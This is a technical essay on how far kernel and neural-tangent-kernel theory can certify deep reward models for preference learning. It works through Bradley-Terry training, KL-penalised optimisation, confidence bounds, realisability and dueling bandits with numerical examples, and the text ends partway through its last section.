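# What kernel-based guarantees can and cannot certify about deep reward models

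## Reward models, kernels and the parts of a guarantee

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust a language model until its answers score well, using the reward model's scores because human judges could never rate all the answers produced during training. A systematic mistake in the scores can therefore affect how the finished language model behaves.

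Much of the mathematics behind this practice comes from an older branch of statistics. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, or as a function that a kernel (a fixed measure of similarity between inputs) can describe. Under such assumptions, one can prove how many comparisons are enough and how far the learned reward can be from the true one. But the networks in use are deep and learn their own features during training. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that theory on learning from a fixed set of comparisons typically assumes linear rewards over known features, which leaves out feature learning. The main question for anyone who wants to certify a reward model is whether the proofs carry over to deep networks.

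### Training on comparisons

Theorists describe a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every answer y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy before any optimisation against the reward, and it usually also writes the answers that people compare. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which sports analysts use to rank teams, assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

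P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Write r̂ for the network's score, y_w for the answer that the person chose and y_l for the other one. The training loss for this comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

Suppose the network scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the actual choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.73) = −0.27, so each training step widens the gap, by less and less as training continues. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, and therefore the predicted probability and the loss. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*,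 a monograph on deep learning theory, that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

The logistic formula rests on assumptions about people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set that yields it: every answer has a definite true utility, each annotator compares the two utilities after adding a personal bias to each, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. They also point out that ranking N separate items from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, whereas a typical preference dataset compares each answer once, giving N/2 comparisons for N answers. That is too few for any method to estimate each answer's reward separately. The network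 has to assume that similar answers deserve similar rewards, and the guarantees below depend on what "similar" means.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a single linear layer that has one output, as in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026). They read the score at the last token of the answer, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives as the standard recipe. The score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. If the rest of the network stayed frozen, the reward would be exactly linear in known features. But *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* trains the rest of the network together with the new layer, so the features change during training. *Calibrating LLM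 Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an intermediate design. It keeps the language model's features frozen, trains five small nonlinear networks on top of them with 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 participants, and averages the networks' scores.

### Two ways of using the scores

One use is to train the policy further. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

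average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy has an exact form. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r̂(x, y)/β + a constant, and hence

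π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives the better of the two answers above (score 1.2) with probability 0.2 and the other (score 0.2) with probability 0.8. The better answer's probability rises to only 0.23 with β = 5, but to 0.65 with β = 0.5 and 0.9998 with β = 0.1.

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) approaches this policy in small steps. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the penalised objective but uses β = 0 in its experiments. Clipping each update and limiting each run to 60 iterations hold the policy near its starting point instead, so a theorem about the exponential formula with a fixed β does not describe these runs.

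The other use, best-of-N sampling, does not change the language model's weights. The system draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. In the same example, it returns the better answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 for N = 4 and 0.97 for N = 16. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because the answer must be among the N draws. The exponential formula has no such limit, and at β = 0.1 it multiplied the odds of the better answer by 22,000.

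The two procedures also have different requirements for the reward model. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same ranking. This is enough for best-of-N, but the exponential formula at a fixed β also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

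### Where learned rewards remain in use

Programs now supply many of the rewards used in training. In mathematics and coding, a checker can compare an answer with a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. For open-ended tasks, recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops single-score reward models. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and the language model itself judges the rest using rubrics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a language model to judge tasks without a checkable answer, but trains that judge on preference pairs with a loss similar to the Bradley-Terry loss.

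Learned rewards are still useful, though. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. On mathematics prompts, training with a program checker raised accuracy on the MATH500 test from 71.6% to 79.8%, and training with a reward model raised it to 78.8%. The difference was larger in open conversation. Chat prompts with a reward model raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 4.3% to 61.2%, while no run that used only a verifier exceeded 35.1%. (Another language model judged those conversations, so the benchmark also relies on a learned model.) *RRC* (2026) compares single-score and judging reward models for open-ended chat, and *CodeScaler* (2026) trains a Bradley-Terry reward model for code, where tests are often available. Kernel theorems apply most directly to single-score models because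 they treat the reward as a fixed function of prompt and answer, whereas a judge that first writes out its reasoning may return different verdicts on the same input.

### Features, kernels and norms

Here z denotes a prompt together with an answer. A feature map φ turns z into a vector, and a linear reward is a weighted sum of its entries, w · φ(z). The kernel of this feature map is the inner product k(z, z′) = φ(z) · φ(z′), which is large when two inputs have similar features. Many methods need only the kernel and never compute the vectors, so the vectors can have a huge or even infinite number of dimensions.

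The functions of the form w · φ(z) make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. A function's RKHS norm is the length of the shortest w that produces it. The norm measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel, so a function that is simple in ordinary terms can have a very large norm.

Kernel ridge regression fits a function to scores s₁, …, s_n by minimising the sum of squared errors plus λ times the function's squared norm. The solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, f(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ), with weights α = (K + λI)⁻¹s, where K is the table of similarities among the training points. With the Bradley-Terry loss instead of squared error, the solution is still a weighted sum of similarities, but the weights have no closed formula.

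Two points are enough to see the behaviour. Let each answer have similarity 1 with itself and k with the other.

| Similarity k between the answers | Smallest norm that scores them +1 and −1 | Smallest norm that scores both +1 | Ridge predictions for scores +1 and −1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 | +0.83 and −0.83 |
| 0.99 | 14.1 | 1.00 | +0.09 and −0.09 |

The squared norm in the second column is sᵀK⁻¹s, which here equals 2/(1 − k). Suppose two versions of a proof differ in one sign, so that one is correct and the other worthless. A kernel that responds to general wording would give them a similarity near 0.99. Ridge regression would then predict almost the same reward for both, even though their labels differ in the training data. A kernel with a feature for the sign would represent the same distinction with a small norm. Whether the true reward has a small norm therefore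 depends on the kernel as well as the reward.

### From a network to a kernel

A neural network f(z; θ) is not linear in its weights θ, but near its starting weights θ₀ it is approximately so. The first-order expansion is

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model. Its feature map is the gradient ∇f(z; θ₀), with one entry per weight, and the corresponding kernel K(z, z′) = ∇f(z; θ₀) · ∇f(z′; θ₀) is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

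One training step shows what this kernel does. For the comparison with a gap of 1, gradient descent with step size η moves the weights by 0.27η times (∇f(z_w) − ∇f(z_l)), where z_w and z_l are the prompt with the chosen and the rejected answer. The score of any other input z therefore changes by about

0.27η · [K(z, z_w) − K(z, z_l)].

Training on a comparison raises the score of every answer that is more similar to the winner than to the loser, as measured by the NTK. One part of this kernel comes from the last hidden layer's features, which a frozen network would also use, and the rest comes from the hidden layers' weights.

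Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, for fully connected networks whose weights start as random Gaussian numbers, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed one as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. This limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that, under smoothness conditions on the nonlinearity, the kernel in this limit stays constant over any fixed stretch of training. Training an infinitely wide network with squared loss is therefore kernel regression, and training it to the end gives the function with the smallest RKHS norm among those that fit the data. A reward model has finite width and starts from pretrained weights, so the theorem does not cover it directly. One can still compute the kernel, called the empirical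 NTK, from the actual network at those weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) use the empirical NTK in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They describe training as kernel behaviour only if each update changes the output as the first-order expansion predicts and the gradients stay close to their values before training.

The second condition is the harder one. A toy model with two weights, f(z) = a·b·z, has the NTK (a² + b²)·z·z′. If it starts at a = b = 1 and is trained towards 4z, both weights end at 2 and the kernel grows from 2zz′ to 8zz′. The linear approximation puts both weights at 2.5, where the real model returns 6.25z. Taking smaller training steps does not prevent this, because each step can be nearly linear while the kernel still quadruples over the run. If the model instead starts at a = b = 10 with the target 103z, its output must change by the same 3z,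 but the weights move only to 10.15, the kernel changes by 3%, and the linear approximation is almost exact.

The second start is in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this is caused by scale, not width as such. By their test for squared loss, training is lazy when the distance to the target times the model's curvature, divided by its squared slope, is far below 1. In the toy model, this ratio is 1.5 for the first start and 0.015 for the second.

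In feature learning, by contrast, the internal features change in response to the data, and the NTK changes with them. In a real network the kernel changes in shape as well as size, so training can separate two answers that looked alike at the start. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition lost accuracy when forced into the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training probably does not explain the success of deep networks. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model is gentler than training an image network from scratch, so their finding does not settle the question for reward models.

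### The parts of a guarantee

The simplest kernel guarantee fits on one line. Suppose that the true reward r has RKHS norm at most B, and that the data give the exact rewards of a few answers. Let r̂ be the smallest-norm function that fits them. Then for every input z

|r(z) − r̂(z)| ≤ B · s(z), with s(z)² = k(z, z) − k_zᵀK⁻¹k_z,

where k_z lists the similarities of z to the training answers. Take the two answers with similarity 0.5 and rewards +1 and −1, and a third answer with similarity 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The estimate for the third is 0.4 and s is 0.79. If B = 3, its reward lies between −2.0 and 2.8. Someone who knew only B could already have said between −3 and 3.

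Any guarantee has the same five parts as this one: assumptions, a bounded quantity, a probability, constants and a distribution of inputs. This one assumes that the kernel is the right one, that B really bounds the norm, and that the data contain no noise. It bounds the error at one answer, while other theorems bound an average error or the quality of the final policy. It holds with probability 1, but human choices are noisy, so a theorem about real comparisons usually holds with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, and the bound widens as δ shrinks. The most important constant is B, which nobody observes. The bound holds for every z but becomes useless for answers unlike those in the data, whereas a bound on average error holds only for answers drawn from the same distribution as the training answers.

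For a more realistic case, Sun and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for reward models that are small neural networks on top of a known embedding. The theorem assumes that the true preference probabilities are smooth functions of the embedding. It bounds the expected error in those probabilities (a KL divergence, capped to keep it finite) on comparisons between answers from the model before alignment. It gives no values for its constants and holds for "sufficiently large n", where n is the number of comparisons. The bound scales as log²(n) times a negative power of n, whose exponent depends on the embedding's dimension. With 4,096 dimensions, the hidden width of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, and a smoothness of two derivatives (with the theorem's other regularity index at 1), the power is n^(−1/1025). The logarithmic factor then grows faster than this power shrinks, so more data makes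 the bound worse until n passes about 10^890. The theorem shows, as intended, that the method eventually converges, but a developer cannot use it to determine how good a particular reward model is.

Bounds for wide networks in the NTK setting have a different weakness. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites one of order L · √(sᵀK⁻¹s / n) for a network of depth L, where s now lists the n training labels. The numerator is the squared norm from the two-point example. If each new label adds the same amount to it, the bound does not shrink as n grows.

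Four questions follow from these parts, and they apply to any theorem or experiment that someone offers as support for a reward model.

1. What is the proved statement? A bound on average prediction error, a bound on the error at each answer and a bound on the final policy's quality are different results, and only the last concerns the system that people will use.
2. Do the assumptions hold for the networks in use? For kernel results this mostly means asking whether the features stay fixed and whether the true reward has a moderate norm under the kernel they define.
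3. What number comes out? After one puts in realistic sizes and constants, a bound may be vacuous, that is, true but no better than what one knew without it.
4. Does the number survive optimisation? The optimised policy gives other answers than the reference policy did, and it favours those that the reward model overrates, so true quality can fall while the score still rises. Higuchi and colleagues note that a small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself control the value of the policy that results. Experiments point the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judging models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on static tests than models that answered at once, and that advantage usually reversed when policies trained against them.

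## Learning a linear reward from comparisons

Much of the later theory on preference learning builds on a theorem about linear rewards from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The theorem bounds how far the fitted weights can be from the true ones. The paper also constructs an example in which the weights fit the training comparisons well but the resulting policy is bad. A kernel method is a linear method with more features, so kernel guarantees use the same proof technique and have the same problem.

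### The assumptions and the bound

Besides the Bradley-Terry model, the theorem makes three assumptions. First, the features φ(z) are known and fixed, and each feature vector has d entries and length at most L. Second, the true reward is exactly w* · φ(z) for some weight vector w*. This is called realisability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the method can fit. Third, w* has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

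The estimate ŵ is the maximum likelihood estimate, that is, the weight vector of length at most B with the smallest average training loss. Let xᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in comparison i, and let A be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ(A + λI)(ŵ − w*)) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

λ can be any positive number and keeps the matrix invertible. C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified, and γ measures how sharply the logistic loss curves. When λ is negligible, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the training comparisons. It does not by itself limit the error on answers outside those comparisons.

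### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the loss curves upwards around w*. If the model gives probability p to one of the two answers, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, because a person's choice between two very unequal answers reveals almost nothing about how unequal they are. Rewards within ±LB can differ by up to 2LB, so the curvature is never below

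γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

The slope of the loss at w* is an average of the vectors xᵢ, each multiplied by the difference between the person's choice (1 or 0) and the true probability of choosing 1. These differences have mean zero and never exceed 1 in size, so the slope at w* is only noise. The noise adds about 1/n to the slope's squared size in each of d directions. A concentration inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, then implies that the total is below a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ.

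Finally, since ŵ fits the data at least as well as w*, curvature cannot raise the loss between them by more than the slope lowers it. This gives γ · distance² ≤ noise · distance, so distance ≤ noise/γ.

All the weight vectors within this distance of ŵ form a confidence ellipsoid, which contains w* with probability at least 1 − δ. It is narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in directions that few tested. For a new answer z and a reference answer with features v, the error in their reward gap is at most the ellipsoid's radius (the right-hand side of the bound) times

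√((φ(z) − v)ᵀ(A + λI)⁻¹(φ(z) − v)).

This factor is a coverage coefficient. It is smaller when the training comparisons better represent the difference between z and the reference answer. It has the same role as s(z) in the noise-free kernel bound above.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose the last hidden layer has 4,096 features, the developer has 100,000 comparisons, and δ = 0.05. If C = 1, which is close to the value from working out the constants in the proof, and λ is negligible, the radius is 0.2025/γ.

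The lemma as printed has e^(LB) in γ, but its proof in the appendix has e^(2LB), as does the restatement in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). The table uses the exponent from the proof.

| Rewards lie within | Largest gap | 1/γ | Bound on the error in the gaps | Error from predicting a gap of 0 every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 2 | 9.5 | 1.9 | at most 2 |
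| ±2.3 | 4.6 | 101 | 20 | at most 4.6 |
| ±5 | 10 | 22,028 | 4,460 | at most 10 |

The printed exponent would have given 1.0 in the first row and 30 in the last. With the correct exponent, the bound for rewards within ±1 is only slightly better than what a developer would know without any data, and the bounds in the other two rows are vacuous. A reward gap of 4.6 is not extreme, since it means 99 people in 100 prefer the same answer. For rewards within ±5, the bound would need about 20 billion comparisons to match a constant guess of zero.

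The real error is probably much smaller, because the proof treats every comparison as if it were as one-sided as the most one-sided pair possible, and it divides by γ where large-sample theory divides by √γ. Zhu and colleagues also derive the distribution of the estimate as n goes to infinity. For rewards within ±1, this distribution implies a typical error of at most 0.62 in this example. But the result describes only the limit and doesn't give the number of comparisons needed for the approximation to hold.

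The guarantee is weaker when the pairs come from rankings. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI's labellers ranked K answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so the bound for this procedure uses the number of rankings as its sample size. If 100,000 pairs come from 2,778 rankings of nine answers instead of being independent, the bound for rewards within ±1 rises from 1.9 to 11.6. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting each whole ranking at once has a smaller asymptotic variance than splitting it into pairs, and they find the same in simulations with rankings of four and nine answers.

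### A good fit with a bad policy

The example that separates estimation from policy quality has one prompt, four answers and three features. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The data contain n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂, one comparison of a₂ with a₃, and none involving a₄.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ (large n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
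| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The worse answer a₂ wins its single comparison with a₃ with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the constraints allow, because no other comparison gives evidence about that weight. The length limit (B = 2 here) and the requirement that the weights sum to zero stop it at about 1.36. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer then picks a₁, whose true reward is 1.0 below that of the best answer, a₄. More data of the same kind does not help, because it still includes only one comparison of a₂ with a₃. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret, the true reward lost by not using the best policy, is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Yet the fit looks excellent on average, since with 10,000 comparisons the wrong weight adds only 0.024 to the root-mean-square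 error in the training gaps.

Their remedy is pessimism. For each policy, the method computes the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the confidence ellipsoid would give it, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. This amounts to subtracting the radius times the coverage coefficient from the estimated reward. With a₃ as the reference answer, the coefficient of a₁ and a₂ grows like √n, which cancels the shrinking of the radius, so the penalty on these two answers stays large however much data arrives. The coefficient of a₄ is close to 1, because a₄ differs from a₃ exactly as a₁ differs from a₂, and the data contain thousands of comparisons of that difference. The pessimistic policy may choose a₃, with a regret of only 0.1, while the penalty on a₄ is still above 0.1, but it eventually chooses a₄. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated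 100 times, the regret of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero and that of the plain one did not.

The choice of reference answer matters because comparisons only reveal differences between answers. Suppose there are only two answers, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons then test only the second feature. If we measure from zero, the penalty on both answers grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the data determine which is better. If we measure from the second answer instead, the first has a coefficient of at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

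The general theorem bounds the regret of the pessimistic policy by a constant times the radius times the coverage coefficient of the best policy's average features. The proof splits the regret into three parts. The first is the pessimistic value of the best policy minus that of the chosen policy, which cannot be positive because the chosen policy maximizes pessimistic value. The second is the chosen policy's pessimistic value minus its true value, which cannot be positive as long as w* lies in the ellipsoid. Only the third part can be positive, and it is the best policy's true value minus its pessimistic value. The data therefore have to cover the best policy's answers, but not bad answers. The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well.

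When A is invertible and λ is negligible, the squared coefficient of xᵢ averages d over the training comparisons. For 4,096 features, a typical coefficient is about 64, and the certified error for one such pair is 64 × 1.9, or about 120, for rewards within ±1. Averaging the features over many prompts can make the coefficient of a whole policy much smaller. But a better algorithm would not remove the dependence on dimension. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for more than six features and enough data, every method has, on some problem, regret of at least a constant times the coverage limit times √(d/n).

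The exact pessimistic method is also hard to apply to a neural network, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, so uncertainty penalties on trained networks are heuristic substitutes for it. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in ordinary training as another substitute, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

### Frozen features and realisability

The theorem describes the exactly linear case, in which the developer trains only the last layer of a network and freezes the rest. In a footnote, Zhu and colleagues say that InstructGPT could also train the features during reward learning, and that they hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis. They expect the features to change slowly in practice and leave open how to construct a valid confidence bound when the features change.

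The theorem requires the true reward to be linear in the network's features, but freezing the network guarantees this only for the fitted reward. Pretraining shaped those features for predicting text, and there is no general reason to expect human preferences to be a weighted sum of them. With 4,096 weights, a linear reward can match arbitrary gaps on at most 4,096 independent comparisons. Beyond that number, it can match the true gaps only if the true reward happens to fit the features.

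If the last hidden layer maps the two proofs that differ in one sign to the same vector, no weights can separate them, and realisability fails. At the earlier similarity of 0.99, weights of length 14.1 can separate them, but LB is then 14.1 and the bound for 100,000 comparisons is about 4 × 10¹¹. Limiting the rewards directly, instead of through L and B, avoids such a large bound, but the unknown B remains in the term λB². More features or longer weights make realisability more plausible but also make the bound larger.

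Nika and colleagues analyse what happens when the true reward is not linear. Their bound on the regret of a policy trained against the learned reward then includes an extra term of 2ε, where ε is the largest error, over all prompts and answers, of the best linear approximation to the true reward. More data does not reduce this term. On their reward scale from 0 to 1, an approximation that is wrong by 0.5 on even one kind of answer makes the bound vacuous. Their method does not use pessimism, so it also needs comparisons that cover every direction in feature space. They find that direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, can avoid the constant term if the developer lowers the KL penalty at the right rate as the amount of data grows. That result relies on a linearity assumption about the policy.

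For a reward model in which all layers train, Zhu and colleagues offer a more general theorem in an appendix. It allows any reward function whose gradient with respect to the weights is at most α₁ in length and whose second derivative is at most α₂. The matrix A now contains gradients at the true weights in place of fixed features, so the theorem uses the neural tangent kernel's feature map. The bound becomes

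C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B²).

The terms with α₂ do not shrink as n grows. If B = α₁ = 1 and rewards lie within ±1, a second derivative of 0.01 leaves an error of 0.32 even with unlimited data. The paper describes making the bound vanish for nonlinear rewards as an open problem. The theorem still assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the true reward exactly.

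A second difficulty is that d now counts all the trained weights. With 4 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons, the first term of the bound alone is 1,900 for rewards within ±1. This is needlessly pessimistic, because 100,000 comparisons can inform at most 100,000 directions. Counting only those directions lowers the figure to 9.5, which is still well above the bound of 2 that holds without any data.

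### The same argument with a kernel

Because the linear argument counts only the directions that the data can distinguish, it can be extended to kernels, even those with infinitely many features. Li, Yang and Wang (2023) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for a reward whose RKHS norm is at most a known constant. They replace the dimension d with quantities such as the maximal information gain, which is the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/λ) over sets of up to about n inputs, where K is again the table of similarities. This gain is about d · log n for a kernel with d features, and it stays manageable for a kernel with infinitely many as long as most of them contribute little.

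The method first fits the chooser's preferences with kernel logistic regression and then recovers the reward with kernel ridge regression. It finally plans with a pessimistic penalty proportional to

√(k(z, z) − k_zᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k_z),

which is the earlier s(z) with an allowance for noise.

The rate depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, meaning how quickly its successive features lose importance. With finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, or with exponential decay, the regret bound shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, provided that the data cover the best policy. With polynomial decay, where the j-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times j^(−μ), the bound shrinks more slowly and may not shrink at all. For inputs with 4,096 dimensions, and with the theorem's other regularity parameter at its most favourable value, μ must exceed about 92 for the bound to shrink as data is added.

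This result does not carry over directly to reward models for language. Its data are one person's recorded choices among all the available actions in a sequence of H decisions, whereas annotators compare two answers. The bound also contains a factor of e^H times the number of actions. Like 1/γ, the exponential arises because the logistic curve is flat at the extremes, and values can range up to H. For a single decision, e^H is only about 2.7, but if an action is a complete 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ actions.

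### Newer results under the old assumptions

Later work has improved the rates and described policy training better, but it still assumes realisability. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that pessimism is unnecessary when the objective includes a KL penalty. The exponential formula for the best policy implies that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy can make an answer at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. A policy computed from a wrong reward estimate obeys the same limit, so it cannot concentrate on answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Comparisons that cover the reference policy are therefore enough.

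This does not contradict the four-answer example, which has no KL penalty. Even with a penalty, the new theorem would apply only if the reference policy never produced a₄, because the data contain no comparison with that answer.

The theorem assumes a finite list of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. To come within ε of the best penalised objective, it asks for

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · (coverage coefficient) · log(N/δ) / ε

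comparisons, where this coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between how often the reference policy produces a pair of answers and how often the data contain it. Take a million candidates, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a coefficient of 1. With β = 1, about 20,000 comparisons are enough, which is a realistic number. With β = 0.1, the requirement is 13 trillion. The guarantee is useful only while optimisation is gentle, and it concerns the objective after subtracting the KL penalty, not the true reward alone.

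Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticise earlier work for requiring coverage that high-dimensional features rarely have and for treating policy optimisation as exact. They assume a weaker coverage condition and analyse a policy trained by gradient ascent on a finite set of prompts. Its regret is of order 1/√n, plus a term that falls with the number of training steps. They still assume fixed features and a linear, realisable reward. They take the true rewards as given, so their theorem leaves out the error from learning a reward from comparisons.

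The theorem for full coverage has explicit constants, so it can be checked. Under the theorem, training recovers the true weights exactly if there are enough prompts, and the number required depends on the smallest variance σ of the features in any direction. Feature vectors of length at most 1 have a total variance of at most 1, so with 4,096 features σ is at most 1/4,096. Even in the best case, σ = 1/4,096, the theorem requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ prompts for true weights of length at most 1 and a failure probability of 0.05.

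### What the true reward refers to

In all these theorems, the "true reward" is the function that generated the labels, which may not measure how good an answer is. Suppose that annotators tend to prefer confident answers and miss certain errors. The function r that reproduces their choices through the logistic formula then gives higher rewards to confident answers and ignores those errors. A theorem that certifies that the reward model is close to r therefore certifies that the model closely reproduces these biases. Regret has the same limitation because it measures the loss in r.

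There may also be no such function, because the Bradley-Terry model holds only if one score per answer can reproduce all the choice probabilities, and this can fail when people disagree. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers and three equal-sized groups of people. The first group always prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. No group's own preferences are circular, but the population's are, since y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₂, each two times in three.

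A developer can still fit a Bradley-Terry reward to such data, and the fit converges as the data grow. Munos and colleagues show that the limit depends on the policy that produced the answers. A reward model scores each answer by comparison with the others in its training data, so changing the others changes the score. One can calculate the limit exactly for their example. Suppose that the policy gives one answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, and that annotators compare independent draws from it.

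| Answer that the policy mostly gives | Reward of y₁ | Reward of y₂ | Reward of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| y₂ | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |

The best answer differs from row to row, even though the annotators are the same and the data are unlimited. This can also happen when preferences are consistent but the features cannot represent them, because maximum likelihood then favours accuracy on the most frequent pairs.

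Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions do not depend on how often each pair occurred. For models that give each answer a single score, they conclude that developers must refit the reward model after each round of policy training because the policy's answers have changed. In the example, training shifts the policy from mostly giving y₁ to mostly giving y₂. A newly fitted reward model then scores y₃ highest, and after the next round the reward model scores y₁ highest again.

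## Neural dueling bandits: a guarantee for very wide networks

Zhu and colleagues left open how to build a valid confidence bound for a reward model whose features change during training. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, prove one for fully connected networks in which every layer trains, as long as the layers are wide enough. They offer it as a guarantee on the reward models that developers train for language models, and later papers on collecting human comparisons build on it. But the proof requires layers so wide that the bound certifies no existing network. Researchers can also use the formula to decide which answers people should compare, and this use depends much less on the size of the constants.

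### Choosing the next comparison

In a bandit problem, a learner makes a series of choices and gets feedback only on the options it picks. In a dueling bandit, the feedback is a comparison between two options. Here, the learner sees a prompt with J candidate answers in each round and picks two of them. A person then prefers one of the two, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

The first pick is the answer that the network currently scores highest. The second pick is the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its score plus a bonus that measures how uncertain the gap between it and the first pick still is. Suppose three candidates have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and bonuses of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, so the person compares the first answer with the third, which has a low but very uncertain score. Once all the bonuses are small,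 both picks are the same answer. Such a comparison carries no information, so Verma and colleagues leave it out of the training data. In a second version, called Thompson sampling, the learner draws a random score for each candidate, with a spread equal to the bonus, and picks the candidate with the highest draw.

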